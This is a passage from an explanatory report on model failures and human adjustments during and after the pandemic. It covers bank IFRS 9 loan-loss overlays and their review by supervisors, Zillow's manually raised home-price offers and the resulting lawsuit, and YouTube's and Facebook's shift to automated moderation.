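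IFRS 9 also sorts loans into three stages. For a stage 1 loan, the bank provides only for defaults that could happen in the next 12 months. If the risk of default has risen significantly since the bank made the loan, the loan moves to stage 2, and the bank must provide for defaults over the loan's remaining life. Stage 3 contains loans that have already gone bad. Supervisors call loans in stages 1 and 2 "performing".

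The choice of stage can affect the provision more than the estimated probability does. If the company's risk doubles to 4% a year and the loan stays in stage 1, the provision doubles to €1,600. If the loan instead moves to stage 2 with five years left to run, the chance of a default in that time is 1 − 0.96⁵ = 18.5%, and the provision rises to about €7,400 (ignoring repayments and interest).

### How government support misled the models

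Banks estimate default probabilities partly from forecasts of the economy. In this invented example, a bank has lent €1 billion to businesses, would lose 40% of any loan that defaulted, and has learned from past recessions that

yearly default rate = 2% + 0.4 × rise in unemployment − 0.3 × growth in output,

with unemployment in percentage points and growth in percent. In a lockdown year, output falls by 10% and unemployment rises by 4 points, so the model predicts that 2 + 1.6 + 3 = 6.6% of borrowers will default.

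But this time the government pays part of the borrowers' wage bills, and banks let them postpone their loan payments. Suppose this support reaches 80% of borrowers, of whom only 1% default, while the rest default at the predicted rate of 6.6%. The actual default rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6.6% = 2.1%. The following year output grows by 5%, but the support ends, some of the businesses it had kept open fail, and 4% of borrowers default.

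| | Lockdown year | Recovery year |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate predicted by the model | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| Actual default rate | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Provision based on the model | €26.4 million | €2.0 million |
| Actual loss | €8.5 million | €16.0 million |

The model predicts too many defaults in one year and too few in the next. This is concept drift caused by a missing factor, because the default rate at a given level of output and unemployment now also depends on government support. The bank can't fix this by retraining on past recessions, since none of them had support on this scale.

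Payment holidays also hide the outcomes the bank would need to detect its error. A borrower who owes no payment this month can't miss one, so a low default rate in 2020 was weak evidence that borrowers were financially sound. Wage support can distort the employment data used as an input, because it keeps people officially employed while they have no work to do.

### The Bank of England's survey

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed banks and insurers about how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning and data science. Around 35% of the banks reported that the performance of their machine-learning models had suffered, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). That is about nine of the 26 banks that responded, which together held around 88% of UK bank assets. The published results exclude the six insurers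 that responded because they were too few to represent their sector.

The result is weak evidence about loan-loss models. Banks also use machine learning to detect fraud and money laundering and to deal with customers, and the published figures don't separate the models by purpose. The figures also don't show how much accuracy the models had lost, because banks could only describe an effect as small or large.

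Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, think the likely cause was large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment and widespread mortgage payment holidays. These had forced banks to recalibrate both traditional and machine-learning models. Banks also needed to amend the economic scenarios they use for IFRS 9. Half of the banks still said that machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations, and none said they had become less important.

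The Bank of England concluded that banks need to monitor and validate models more continuously. That would help more with a fraud model, whose errors are discovered within weeks or months, than with a model that predicts defaults over the life of a loan.

### Two ways to adjust a provision

Banks corrected their loan-loss estimates before the outcomes were known. *Capturing Emerging and Novel Risks in Credit Loss Provisioning* (2025) describes two kinds of correction, which banks had traditionally used to deal with poorly performing models or to make regulatory models more conservative. An in-model adjustment changes something before or while the model runs, such as an economic forecast, a default probability or the model's calibration. An overlay, or post-model adjustment, changes the model's output afterward.

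One common in-model adjustment changes the weights on economic scenarios. A bank typically calculates the expected loss under several scenarios and averages the results:

expected loss = Σ (weight of scenario × loss in scenario).

Suppose the losses are €6 million in a good scenario, €10 million in a middle one and €40 million in a bad one, with weights of 20%, 50% and 30%. The provision is 1.2 + 5 + 12 = €18.2 million. If managers decide that government support has made the bad scenario half as likely and move 15 percentage points of weight from it to the middle one, the provision falls to €13.7 million.

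To calculate an overlay, the bank estimates the loss from a risk that the model misses and adds it to the model's result. Suppose the bank has lent €50 million to hotels. The model gives them a default probability of 3%, and with a loss given default of 40%, the provision is €0.6 million. Analysts then recalculate the hotels' accounts with half the revenue and find that about 12% of the hotels could no longer pay their debts. This implies a provision of €2.4 million, so the overlay is €1.8 million. A cruder method is to increase the provision for the whole loan book by, for example, 10%, without assessing which borrowers are at risk.

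The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes common standards for bank supervision, examined how banks had made these adjustments. Its sample of 47 institutions in 20 countries held roughly 60% of the assets of EU banking groups that apply international accounting standards, according to a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions. The EBA (2021) found that the pandemic had created conditions that IFRS 9 models were not designed for. Banks had responded with more overlays, whose effect on the final provision varied widely between banks.

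Some of these overlays may have been too small. Default probabilities generally rose in early 2020, but much less at some banks than at others. The banks with smaller increases had added overlays, but in many cases these changed the provision by less than 10%. The EBA's *Main takeaways from the IFRS 9 monitoring report* (2022) questions whether the overlays could make up for such unresponsive models. If a model produces a provision of €100 million when €150 million is needed, a 10% overlay brings the total to only €110 million.

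The EBA was also concerned about adjustments inside the models. Some banks had smoothed the fall in output before entering it, still used pre-pandemic economic forecasts, or changed their scenarios or weights in ways that reduced the effect of the worst case. Government support might justify such changes, as in the example above. But they are harder for an outsider to notice than an overlay, because they leave no separate line in the calculation. Banning overlays would therefore not remove managers' discretion, and might only move it into the model's inputs.

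### Who approves an overlay, and when it ends

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23. It has applied since May 17, 2024 to UK banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

For important models or loan portfolios, an overlay needs the support of senior management and approval at a suitable level, such as the risk committee or the audit committee. The bank must document why it needs the overlay, how to calculate it, and under what conditions to reduce or remove it. Staff should report the model's results to decision-makers both with and without the overlay.

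An independent reviewer then has to check that the overlay is still relevant to the loans, that the reasoning makes business sense, that the data represent the borrowers and that the result is plausible. The reviewer must also find out why the model fell short, since the overlay may be compensating for a defect that the bank should fix. Banks should set triggers in advance so that prolonged use of an overlay prompts a new validation of the model. If they keep adjusting for the same weakness, they should consider recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

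For the hotel overlay, the bank would record the assumed fall in revenue and the resulting €1.8 million. It might also commit to reducing the overlay once it had a year of repayment data from after the payment holidays. Deciding this at the outset matters because some new uncertainty could always justify keeping an overlay. An algorithm phased out EDF's Saturday model as each day's results came in, but a bank has no daily results, so it needs rules and reviewers to phase out an overlay.

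SS1/23 also tells banks to evaluate, as part of routine monitoring, how their adjustments have performed. The PRA did not mean to discourage adjustments in general. *PS6/23*, which accompanied the final version, describes changing the text to acknowledge that they are an important tool for managing risk.

### The European Central Bank's review

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In November 2022 it asked 51 of them, almost half, how their provisions covered new risks such as inflation, energy shortages and geopolitical conflict. It repeated the exercise a year later with 53 banks, and published the results in *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024).

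Overlays made up roughly a quarter of provisions on performing loans, with no visible downward trend since the pandemic. Many people had expected the share to shrink as banks collected more data. The ECB considers it plausible that the share stayed high because the new risks are too numerous, and their interactions too complex, for the old models. It adds that its own pressure on banks to cover new risks may also have kept overlays high. The share varied widely between banks, which the review attributes partly to differences in models and risks and partly to unsupported methods and too much reliance on subjective estimates.

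A third of the banks lacked a sound process for turning information into an overlay. Some used a single "umbrella" overlay for many different risks, so nobody could tell whether it was large enough to cover any one of them. Banco de España, Spain's central bank, notes that the ECB's conclusions could also apply to overlays that banks use to compensate for other shortcomings in their models.

The most serious problems concerned how banks assigned loans to stages. Many banks added an overlay because they thought some borrowers had become riskier, but left those borrowers' loans in stage 1. The ECB calls this a contradiction. In the €100,000 example, a bank that doubled the default probability through an overlay but kept the loan in stage 1 would set aside €1,600 instead of about €7,400. Only 49% of the banks said their adjustments at least partly affected the choice of stage, up from 43% the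 year before. Banks whose adjustments did not affect the stage had lower provisions relative to their loans, although this comparison doesn't establish how much of the difference the practice caused.

Another group of banks, between 12% and 21% depending on the risk, made no specific adjustment and relied on their existing models to pick up new risks through forecasts of economic output. The ECB objects that a trade war could bankrupt exporters without reducing total output. A model based on the average loss of income can also underestimate defaults, because defaults rise faster than losses of income. Suppose 1% of companies default if their income is unchanged, 2% if it falls by 10%, and 20% if it falls by 30%. If a third of a bank's borrowers are exporters that lose 30% of their income and the others lose nothing, the average fall is 10%, and the model predicts a default rate of 2%. The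 true rate is (20% + 1% + 1%) / 3 = 7.3%. Someone who knows which borrowers are exporters can correct this, but only by adjusting for those borrowers separately.

### Overlays and profits

The ECB also compared the banks' provisions at the end of 2023 with their profits before provisions, measuring both as a share of performing loans. Banks with higher profits tended to have larger overlays, a relationship that was statistically significant at the 95% level. Provisions from the models alone showed no correlation with profits.

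This pattern suggests earnings management, in which managers choose accounting estimates to report the profits they want. A bank can add to its overlay in a good year and release it in a poor one, as in this invented example.

| | Good year | Poor year |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before provisions | €100 million | €60 million |
| Provisions from the model | €20 million | €20 million |
| Change in overlay | €15 million added | €15 million released |
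| Reported profit | €65 million | €55 million |

Without the overlay, profit would have fallen from €80 million to €40 million, so the overlay makes the bank look much steadier than it is. Managers have less room to smooth profit through the model's provisions, because these follow from a formula and its inputs, although managers can influence those too.

The finding fits earlier ECB research, which found that total provisions were correlated with profits. However, it comes from a comparison between banks on a single date, whereas smoothing happens within one bank over several years. High interest rates could also explain the finding without any smoothing. They were among the new risks that banks were supposed to cover in 2023, and they can raise a bank's income while making it harder for borrowers to repay, so banks that gained most from high rates might have had good reason for larger overlays.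 The models' provisions would not show the same pattern if the models were insensitive to interest rates, and the ECB names this insensitivity as one reason why banks needed overlays for commercial real estate.

The ECB describes overlays only as "a potential tool for earnings management" and says that the finding does not count against overlays in general. To settle the matter, researchers would have to follow the same banks through good and bad years and account for the risks each one faced. Bank managers have an even more direct interest than demand planners in the number they adjust, because it changes the profit on which investors judge them.

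The ECB's recommendation that accountants be more involved in setting overlays is in tension with this finding. At 44% of the banks, responsibilities were unclear and the finance and business departments had little or no part in setting overlays, which left most of the work to the risk department. The ECB wants more input from accountants because they have long experience with risks that can't be modelled statistically. But the finance department also prepares the bank's profit figures, so it may be more tempted to use overlays to smooth them. Its involvement would be safer with the kind of independent review that SS1/23 calls for.

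### Why the ECB still prefers overlays

Despite these problems, the ECB considers an overlay based on sound methods the best way to handle a risk with too little data to model. It ranks forcing the risk into a statistical model second and ignoring it last, because banks that ignore it systematically underestimate future losses.

Suppose a bank has 12 years of records and wants its model to learn how energy shortages affect defaults. If the records contain only one shortage, which came just after the pandemic payment holidays ended, the model can't separate the effect of the shortage from the effect of payments resuming. It may attribute postponed defaults to energy prices and then predict too many defaults in the next shortage. Adding the new input can also distort what the model had learned about ordinary risks. An overlay keeps the guess about energy shortages separate from the model, so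 people can inspect it, change it and eventually remove it.

This argument is convincing as long as banks do these things. The third of banks without a sound process were not getting the benefit, and an overlay based on a manager's unexplained opinion may be no more accurate than a poorly fitted model. Folpmers (2024), in *The ECB’s Paper on Novel Risks and IFRS 9 Overlays*, calls the ECB's guidance flawed and a missed opportunity, though he agrees that losses from emerging risks are difficult to estimate with traditional models.

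According to the ECB, the more a bank learns about what could go wrong, the more it usually has to set aside, because loan losses are occasionally very large. A bank that wants to report higher profits therefore has a reason not to improve its methods. This incentive tends to lower provisions, whereas the large overlays of profitable banks raise them, so a supervisor who looked only for excessive provisions would miss its effect.

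### Did overlays predict losses?

The ECB's review compares overlays with profits instead of the losses that followed, which would show more directly whether the overlays improved the forecasts. Like a planner's adjustment, an overlay in the right direction improves the forecast only if it is less than twice the size needed.

Checking one overlay against one year's losses proves little, because a provision is an average of possible losses, weighted by their probability. If there is a 10% chance of losing €100 million and a 90% chance of losing €10 million, the correct provision is €19 million, which will be far too much or far too little. A fair test needs many portfolios over several years. The EBA said in its second report on IFRS 9, in November 2023, that overlays were becoming an integral part of how banks calculate provisions and still involved too much judgment. It also identified backtesting,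 which compares past predictions with outcomes, as an area where banks needed to invest more.

The available evidence on what happened after 2020 is indirect. *Financial reporting of European banks in the context of Covid-19* (2021), a study of 26 banks by the audit firm Mazars, reports that their charges for expected losses fell by an average of 86% in the first half of 2021. Nine of the banks recorded a net gain because they released more provisions than they added. This group included most of the banks whose charges had risen most in 2020. In hindsight, they had set aside too much, but their forecasts may have been reasonable, since nobody knew in 2020 how long governments would support borrowers.

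The overlays mostly remained in place. Mazars found that all 18 banks that disclosed the amounts still had overlays that increased their total provisions. This is consistent with the recovery year in the earlier example, when the model predicted hardly any defaults because output was growing, but someone who knew that support was ending had reason to add to its result. It is equally consistent with managers keeping a reserve they could release later. Only later losses could distinguish between these explanations, and the 2021 accounts came too early to show those losses.

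### Tariffs and supervision in 2025 and 2026

Damyanova and Lozano (2025) reported for S&P Global that banks' differing judgments about the American tariffs of April 2025 made it hard to compare the banks' financial health, as overlays had during the pandemic. According to the consultancy Zanders, overlays as a share of provisions rose at some Dutch banks and fell at others between 2023 and 2025. ABN AMRO and ING accounted for geopolitical risks through their pessimistic scenarios instead of a separate overlay, so a smaller overlay does not necessarily mean that a bank is less cautious.

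In February 2026, d-fine's *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* noted that some European banks still had overlays worth 50% to 60% of their pandemic peak, which left them substantial room to manage their earnings. d-fine is a consultancy that advises banks on such models, so it has an interest in the subject, but its point agrees with the ECB's finding. The remaining overlays are not necessarily left over from the pandemic, since a bank may have removed its pandemic adjustment and added others for energy or trade. The PRA therefore wants banks to attach a reason and a condition for removal to each overlay.

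According to d-fine, the ECB has made provisions for new risks a supervisory priority for 2026 to 2028 and has said it will use its full legal powers. In its 2024 review, the ECB had already warned that it might require individual banks to follow a specific provisioning policy. In the UK, the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) extended the use of SS1/23, so that since April 16, 2026, banks with approved internal models have also had to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23. Stress tests estimate how a bank would fare in a severe downturn, so these models also have to predict losses in conditions that may have few past examples.

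## Zillow's home-buying business, 2021

Zillow, which runs some of the most visited property websites in the United States, closed its home-buying business in November 2021 after overpaying for thousands of homes. Its chief executive, Richard Barton, said the company could not predict home prices accurately enough. According to the record of a shareholder lawsuit, people at Zillow had raised the algorithm's prices at a time when the business was buying far fewer homes than they wanted. This contradicts the common account that blames an unsupervised algorithm. Unlike a bank's overlay, which changes the profit the bank reports, these adjustments changed the prices Zillow paid.

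Zillow settled the lawsuit in October 2026 without admitting wrongdoing, so many of the details remain allegations. But Zillow agrees that it adjusted the prices by hand and that the adjusted prices turned out to be too high.

### How Zillow priced a home

Zillow Offers, which opened in April 2018, bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarized how shareholders said Zillow priced the homes. By their account, pricing started with the Zestimate, Zillow's published estimate of a home's current value, which covers more than 100 million homes. When an owner asked for an offer, a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate and recommended a figure. Computer models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how much its value would change in that time.

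In this invented example, the Zestimate is $400,000, and the expert subtracts $10,000 because the roof is old. The model forecasts that prices will rise by 4% before Zillow can resell the home, so the expected resale price is $390,000 × 1.04 = $405,600. Zillow subtracts its costs and a small margin to set its offer. If prices instead rise by 10%, the home will resell for $429,000, and Zillow could have offered $23,400 more. An owner with a better offer from someone else will refuse Zillow's.

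The expert could correct the estimate for private information such as the state of the roof. The models forecast price growth after the expert had finished. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as the initial offer in some markets, with no expert involved.

### Missed targets and "Project Ketchup"

When Barton returned as chief executive in February 2019, he set a target of buying and selling 5,000 homes a month, or 15,000 a quarter. The shareholders say Zillow hoped to reach it by 2024. In the two quarters before the overlays, Zillow bought an average of 1,823 homes a quarter. Opendoor and Offerpad, its main rivals, had started earlier and were ahead.

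One reason was concept drift, as home prices rose unusually fast during the pandemic. According to former employees, Zillow concluded that it was underestimating the increase. On June 15, 2021, as part of its response, Zillow announced a new version of its Zestimate model that could react more quickly to market trends.

The other response, according to the complaint, was Project Ketchup, a plan to catch up on purchases. Managers raised the prices set by the algorithm and pricing analysts by adding "overlays". *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), a later order from the same court, puts the alleged increase at up to 7%, while the 2022 order gives an average of 4% to 8% across all markets between late spring and August 2021. Some former employees said Zillow was paying up to $100,000 more per home. The project was known inside the company, which gave staff Project Ketchup T-shirts and water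 bottles that looked like ketchup bottles.

An overlay of this kind can outweigh an analyst's correction. If an analyst reduces a $400,000 estimate to $390,000 because the roof is bad, a 7% overlay raises it to $417,300. The correction still lowers the offer, which would otherwise have been $428,000, but Zillow offers more than the algorithm's original estimate, which assumed a good roof.

Purchases rose to 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021. The shareholders allege that Zillow tried to recover some of the cost by doing fewer renovations and paying contractors less for them. Many contractors then refused the work, and unsold homes piled up. Delays add interest and upkeep costs and make the original forecast less reliable, because a home that Zillow expected to sell in three months may sell in six, after the market has changed again.

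### The closure

The housing market cooled that summer. On October 18, Zillow said it had stopped buying homes for the rest of the year because of a backlog in renovations. Two weeks later, analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, reported that Zillow had listed many of its homes for less than it paid. Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its request for the Supreme Court to hear the case, gives KeyBanc's figure as 66%. News reports on November 1 said Zillow wanted to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each.

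Zillow announced the closure the next day and said it would cut its workforce by 25%. According to Hagens Berman (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholders, Zillow reduced the recorded value of homes it had bought in the third quarter by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes it would buy in the fourth. Together these give the total of up to $569 million in the court record, or about $30,000 to $32,000 for each of the nearly 18,000 homes for which Zillow had overpaid. The share price fell 32% in two days, as Stempel (2026) reported in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*.

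Zillow's competitors said they were still buying homes, so the slowdown did not drive every home-buying company out of the market. This alone doesn't show that the competitors priced homes better than Zillow did.

### Why an unbiased model can still lose money

A company that buys homes with a pricing model has a problem that a grid operator or a grocer doesn't, because owners can refuse its offers. Owners also know things the company doesn't, such as that the basement is damp or that someone else has offered more. They tend to accept offers that are too high and refuse those that are too low, a pattern economists call adverse selection. The company can therefore lose money on the homes it buys even if its offers are right on average.

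Suppose Zillow makes offers on 1,000 homes, each worth $400,000 to it after all costs. Half the offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If an offer is exactly right, 25% of owners accept, and every percentage point above or below changes this share by 3 points. Then 40% accept the high offers and 10% accept the low ones. Zillow buys 200 homes for $420,000 and 50 homes for $380,000, so its average overpayment is

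(200 × 5% − 50 × 5%) / 250 = 3%.

The next table compares this with three changes Zillow could make.

| | Homes bought | Average overpayment | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers 5% too high or too low | 250 | 3.0% | $3.0 million |
| Same errors, all offers reduced by 3 points | 160 | 1.7% | $1.1 million |
| Same errors, all offers raised by 5 points | 400 | 6.9% | $11.0 million |
| Offers only 2% too high or too low | 250 | 0.5% | $0.5 million |

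Subtracting the average overpayment of 3% from every offer doesn't solve the problem, because owners then refuse nearly all the low offers and still accept many of the high ones. Raising every offer by 5 points increases purchases by 60% but nearly quadruples the total overpayment. A more accurate model lets Zillow buy as many homes as before with a sixth of the total overpayment.

A human check on individual homes would be most useful after owners had accepted Zillow's offers but before Zillow was committed to buying, because overestimates are concentrated among accepted offers. An overlay on all homes can't single out this group.

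Managers learn within days that an offer was too low, because the owner refuses it and purchases fall short, but they may not learn that an offer was too high until they resell the home. Hagens Berman's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), the shareholders' answer to Zillow's petition, quotes Barton's statement that Zillow had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. Managers who went by the latest purchase figures would therefore have seen much more evidence for raising offers than for lowering them.

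### Was it the algorithm or the people?

In November 2021, Barton said that Zillow had been "unable to accurately forecast future home prices". The shareholders say that managers knowingly overrode the forecasts to buy more homes. Zillow Group gave a third explanation in its 2026 petition, saying that it had made adjustments to avoid offering owners too little while prices were rising at an unprecedented rate, and that these adjustments overshot when price growth slowed in the summer of 2021.

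Zillow's own results give its version some support. Jeremy Wacksman, then its chief operating officer, told investors in September 2021 that the company aimed for a profit or loss of no more than 2% per home. It had made nearly 6% on homes sold in the second quarter, and he attributed much of this to rising prices. Zillow could have paid several percent more for those homes and still met its goal. Someone who expected prices to keep rising as fast could have chosen an overlay of 4% to 6% simply to correct the model.

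But Zillow had bought those homes months earlier, and the overlay applied to homes it would sell months later. If the model would price a home at $380,000, a 5% overlay raises the price to $399,000. That is almost exactly right if the market is rising fast and the home resells for $400,000. If growth slows and the home resells for $380,000, the overlay costs Zillow $19,000.

The size of the losses suggests that the overlays, rather than the prices underneath them, were the main source of the overpayment. For any group of homes,

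overpayment ≈ overlay − amount by which the model's price was too low.

Zillow disclosed that it had overpaid by an average of 5% to 7%, and the court noted in 2024 that this was approximately the size of the alleged overlays. If both figures are right, the overlays account for nearly all of the overpayment, and the prices from the algorithm and the analysts were about right by then. This is only a rough inference, because the averages may cover different homes and adverse selection would add to the overpayment. It also doesn't establish motive, since an honest forecast that prices would keep climbing would have produced the same loss as a deliberate decision to overpay.

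Most of the evidence about motive comes from former employees whom the complaint does not name. One said that management announced in May or June 2021 that it would systematically increase the algorithm's recommendations as part of a more aggressive buying strategy. Another recalled that in July or August an employee asked Barton about the backlog of homes, and that Barton said the plan to clear it might include slowing or stopping purchases. Zillow's purchases that quarter were still the highest of the year.

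Zillow acknowledges that it wanted volume but disputes that this goal made its prices wrong. It says in its petition that it put scale ahead of large profits on each home because it wanted to serve as many customers as possible and would have lost them to better deals if it had tried to earn too much. The court documents describe purchase targets but not how Zillow paid its managers, so they don't establish that anyone earned a bonus for overpaying. Still, a purchase counted toward the target at once, while any loss on it appeared months later.

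A manager who uses an overlay to correct a forecast will compare new sale prices with the model's predictions and reduce the overlay as the gap closes. If comparable homes sell for 6% above the model's prediction in May, 3% above it in July and at the predicted price in September, the overlay should fall from 6% to 3% to zero. A manager using the overlay to meet a purchase target has no reason to reduce it until purchases reach that target. Because data from its own resales arrived late, Zillow would have needed to track other people's sales of similar homes to reduce the overlay in time.

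People were therefore supervising the algorithm, contrary to the common account. They noticed that it was underestimating how fast prices would rise, and they intervened. Their correction then overestimated the rise, and this error affected many more homes.

### What the courts decided

The shareholders sued over what Zillow had told investors, not over how it priced homes. On August 5, 2021, Zillow attributed the surge in purchases to strong demand and progress in its pricing models, without mentioning the overlays.

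In December 2022, Judge Thomas Zilly let most of the case proceed. A judge must accept the complaint's factual allegations as true at that stage, so his description of Project Ketchup is not a finding of fact. Zillow argued that adjusting its models was no different from adding overlays to them. Zilly replied that this contradicted the complaint, which described the models as automated and the overlays as human decisions. In August 2024 he let the shareholders sue as a group, because Zillow had not shown that its statements had no effect on the share price.

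A three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in September 2025. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), the panel held that the bad news of autumn 2021 was related closely enough to Zillow's earlier statements for the case to continue as a class action. It did not decide whether Zillow had committed fraud. It also noted Zillow's argument that the company first revealed the manual overlays on November 9 and 17, after announcing the closure. That timing may help explain why so many people blamed the algorithm.

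| | Shareholders' allegation | Zillow's position | Court rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the price increases | To reach purchase targets | To keep up with rising home prices | No finding after a trial |
| Cause of the surge in purchases | Offers above market value | Existing demand in a competitive market | The allegation was plausible |
| Statements about better pricing models | Misleading, because overlays drove the purchases | True, because the models did improve | Close enough to the later bad news for a class action |

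Zillow asked the Supreme Court in June 2026 to reverse the Ninth Circuit. In Zillow Group's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026), its lawyers argued that the models had improved, though not enough to save the business, and that the company had never promised perfect predictions. The justices declined to hear the case on October 5, according to the Court's docket for *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026). This left the class action in place without deciding who was right. Wolfe (2026), in *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*, quotes Zillow's lawyers as saying that the company had disclosed the risks of a new business that "simply did not work out".

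Three weeks later, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case. Stempel reports that insurance will cover about $48 million of it. A judge must still approve the settlement. If that happens, the trial scheduled for September 2027 will not take place, so no jury will decide why Zillow raised its offers.

### When estimates influence prices

Zillow publishes its estimates, so they can affect the prices they are supposed to predict. A seller who sees an estimate of $420,000 may ask for that amount, and a buyer may accept it as fair. Let V be the price a home would fetch if nobody had seen an estimate, E the published estimate, and a the weight that buyer and seller give it. The sale price is then

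S = a × E + (1 − a) × V.

If V is $400,000, E is $420,000 and a is 0.5, the home sells for $410,000. The estimate was $20,000 too high, but a company that checks it against the sale price will find an error of only $10,000. The model's estimates also improve more slowly. If each update moves the estimate halfway to the latest sale price, the next estimate is $415,000, compared with $410,000 if the buyer and seller had ignored the first one.

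A company that buys homes can add to this effect. If it buys one in ten of the homes sold recently in a neighborhood and pays 7% above market value, the average sale price there rises by 0.7%. A model that learns from those sales will raise its estimates, and managers may then add another 7%. Models that react faster to recent sales, as Zillow's new Zestimate was meant to, would reflect such an increase sooner.

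The lawsuit did not settle whether this happened in 2021, since it concerned statements to investors. Engineers can remove the second effect by leaving the company's own purchases out of the training data. The first is harder, because the company cannot observe what a home would have sold for without an estimate. It could measure the effect by hiding estimates for a random sample of homes and comparing their sale prices with those of similar homes whose estimates remained public.

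## YouTube moderation after reviewers were sent home

In March 2020, YouTube sent home most of the people who checked videos for rule violations and let its software remove many more videos without human review. Removals nearly doubled in the following quarter, and so did the share of appeals that succeeded. While managers at Zillow added their own judgment to a model's output, YouTube took people out of decisions they had been making, so its figures give some idea of what the reviewers had contributed.

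### How software and reviewers divided the work

A classifier here is a program that estimates the probability that a video breaks YouTube's rules. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, classifiers normally detected potentially harmful videos and sent them to reviewers, who decided what to remove. Each quarter, reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos, and their decisions also served as new training data. YouTube's answers to common questions about enforcement say that software can remove spam and new copies of previously rejected videos without review.

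YouTube announced on March 16, 2020 that it would rely more on technology and might accidentally remove some acceptable videos. Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* warned that automated systems were not always as accurate as reviewers and that appeals might take longer.

After reviewers were sent home, YouTube chose to remove more videos automatically rather than limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could check. Limiting enforcement would have kept its decisions accurate but left more harmful videos online. YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety than for any other area, and removals of videos its systems flagged in those two areas more than tripled. These removals included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

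The company also tried to limit the harm that mistakes caused uploaders. It stopped issuing strikes, penalties that can lead to a channel's removal, for videos that no person had reviewed, unless the software had flagged them with very high confidence. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. Twitter similarly promised not to suspend accounts permanently based on automated decisions alone (Pérez, 2021, *The "Hate Speech" Policies of Major Platforms During the COVID-19 Pandemic*).

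### Removals, appeals and restored videos

| | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos restored | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 24,000 | 22% |
| January to March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% |
| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |
| A later quarter, before 2025 | 9.1 million | 369,000 | 46,000 | 13% |

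The 2019 figures are those Tubefilter (2020) reported at the time. YouTube revised its appeal data that June, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others. The last row comes from Google's *Transparency Report*. YouTube says removals more than doubled in the spring of 2020, but the counts rose by 87%.

Uploaders appealed 2.9% of removals, compared with 2.7% before, and won about half of their appeals, twice the earlier rate. The error rate for all removals can't be inferred from these appeals, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Restored videos made up only 1.4% of removals, but this probably underestimates the mistakes. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), most of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, so many uploaders may not have thought an appeal was worth the trouble.

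Reviewers began returning in larger numbers in September 2020. Tubefilter reported on September 21 that Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, had told the Financial Times about the change. Removals fell to 7.9 million in the third quarter, and nearly all of the decline was in videos that software had detected first. Most of that quarter had passed before Mohan spoke, so YouTube had probably already started to narrow its automatic removals or bring some reviewers back. Removals rose to 9.3 million in the fourth quarter, even with more reviewers at work. The total is therefore a poor measure of over-removal, and it also depends on what people upload.

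More appeals would have succeeded even if the classifiers had worked as well as they did in February, because YouTube was now acting on predictions that it would previously have sent to a person for review. None of these figures therefore shows that the classifiers had become less accurate.

### Why Facebook removed less

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March 2020, but it then removed less suicide and self-injury content from both Facebook and Instagram, and less child nudity and sexual exploitation content from Instagram. Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, attributed this to the shortage of reviewers (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*).

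The Facebook figures are weaker evidence for this explanation than they look. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* reports that the company acted on 911,000 pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the second quarter of 2020, down from 1.7 million in the first. But the number had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, so most of the decline came by the end of the first quarter, when reviewers had been absent for only about two weeks.

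Instagram's figures are more consistent with a shortage of reviewers. Its removals for child nudity and exploitation fell from about 1 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 481,000 in the second, then returned to 1.0 million in the third, according to *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020). Removals for suicide and self-injury rose from 277,400 in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third. The company had brought some reviewers back by then, but it had also improved its software.

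Rosen explained in Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020) that these categories depended on people partly because the material was too graphic to review at home with family nearby. He also said software can apply one reviewer's decision to many other posts. Suppose reviewers confirm 100 new harmful images a day, and software finds and removes 20 copies of each. If the reviewers can confirm only 50, the platform fails to remove the other 50 images and their 1,000 copies.

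In the same quarter, Facebook's removals of hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million. Rosen attributed the increase mainly to better automatic detection. Pérez argues that the published data aren't enough to separate the effect of better detection from a real increase in hate speech during the pandemic.

Facebook, unlike YouTube, also stopped offering many appeals. The digital rights group EFF examined how many posts Instagram restored after removing them as terrorist content. In the first quarter, the company restored 500 after an appeal and 190 without one. In the second, with no appeals, it restored only 70, although it removed more than 380,000. But on Facebook itself, the company restored 533,000 posts removed as terrorist content without any appeals, far more than in the previous quarter. A platform can therefore find some of its mistakes without appeals. Facebook looked for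 patterns in complaints from users who disagreed with a removal, but those users could not count on anyone reviewing their own case.

### Deciding which videos need a person

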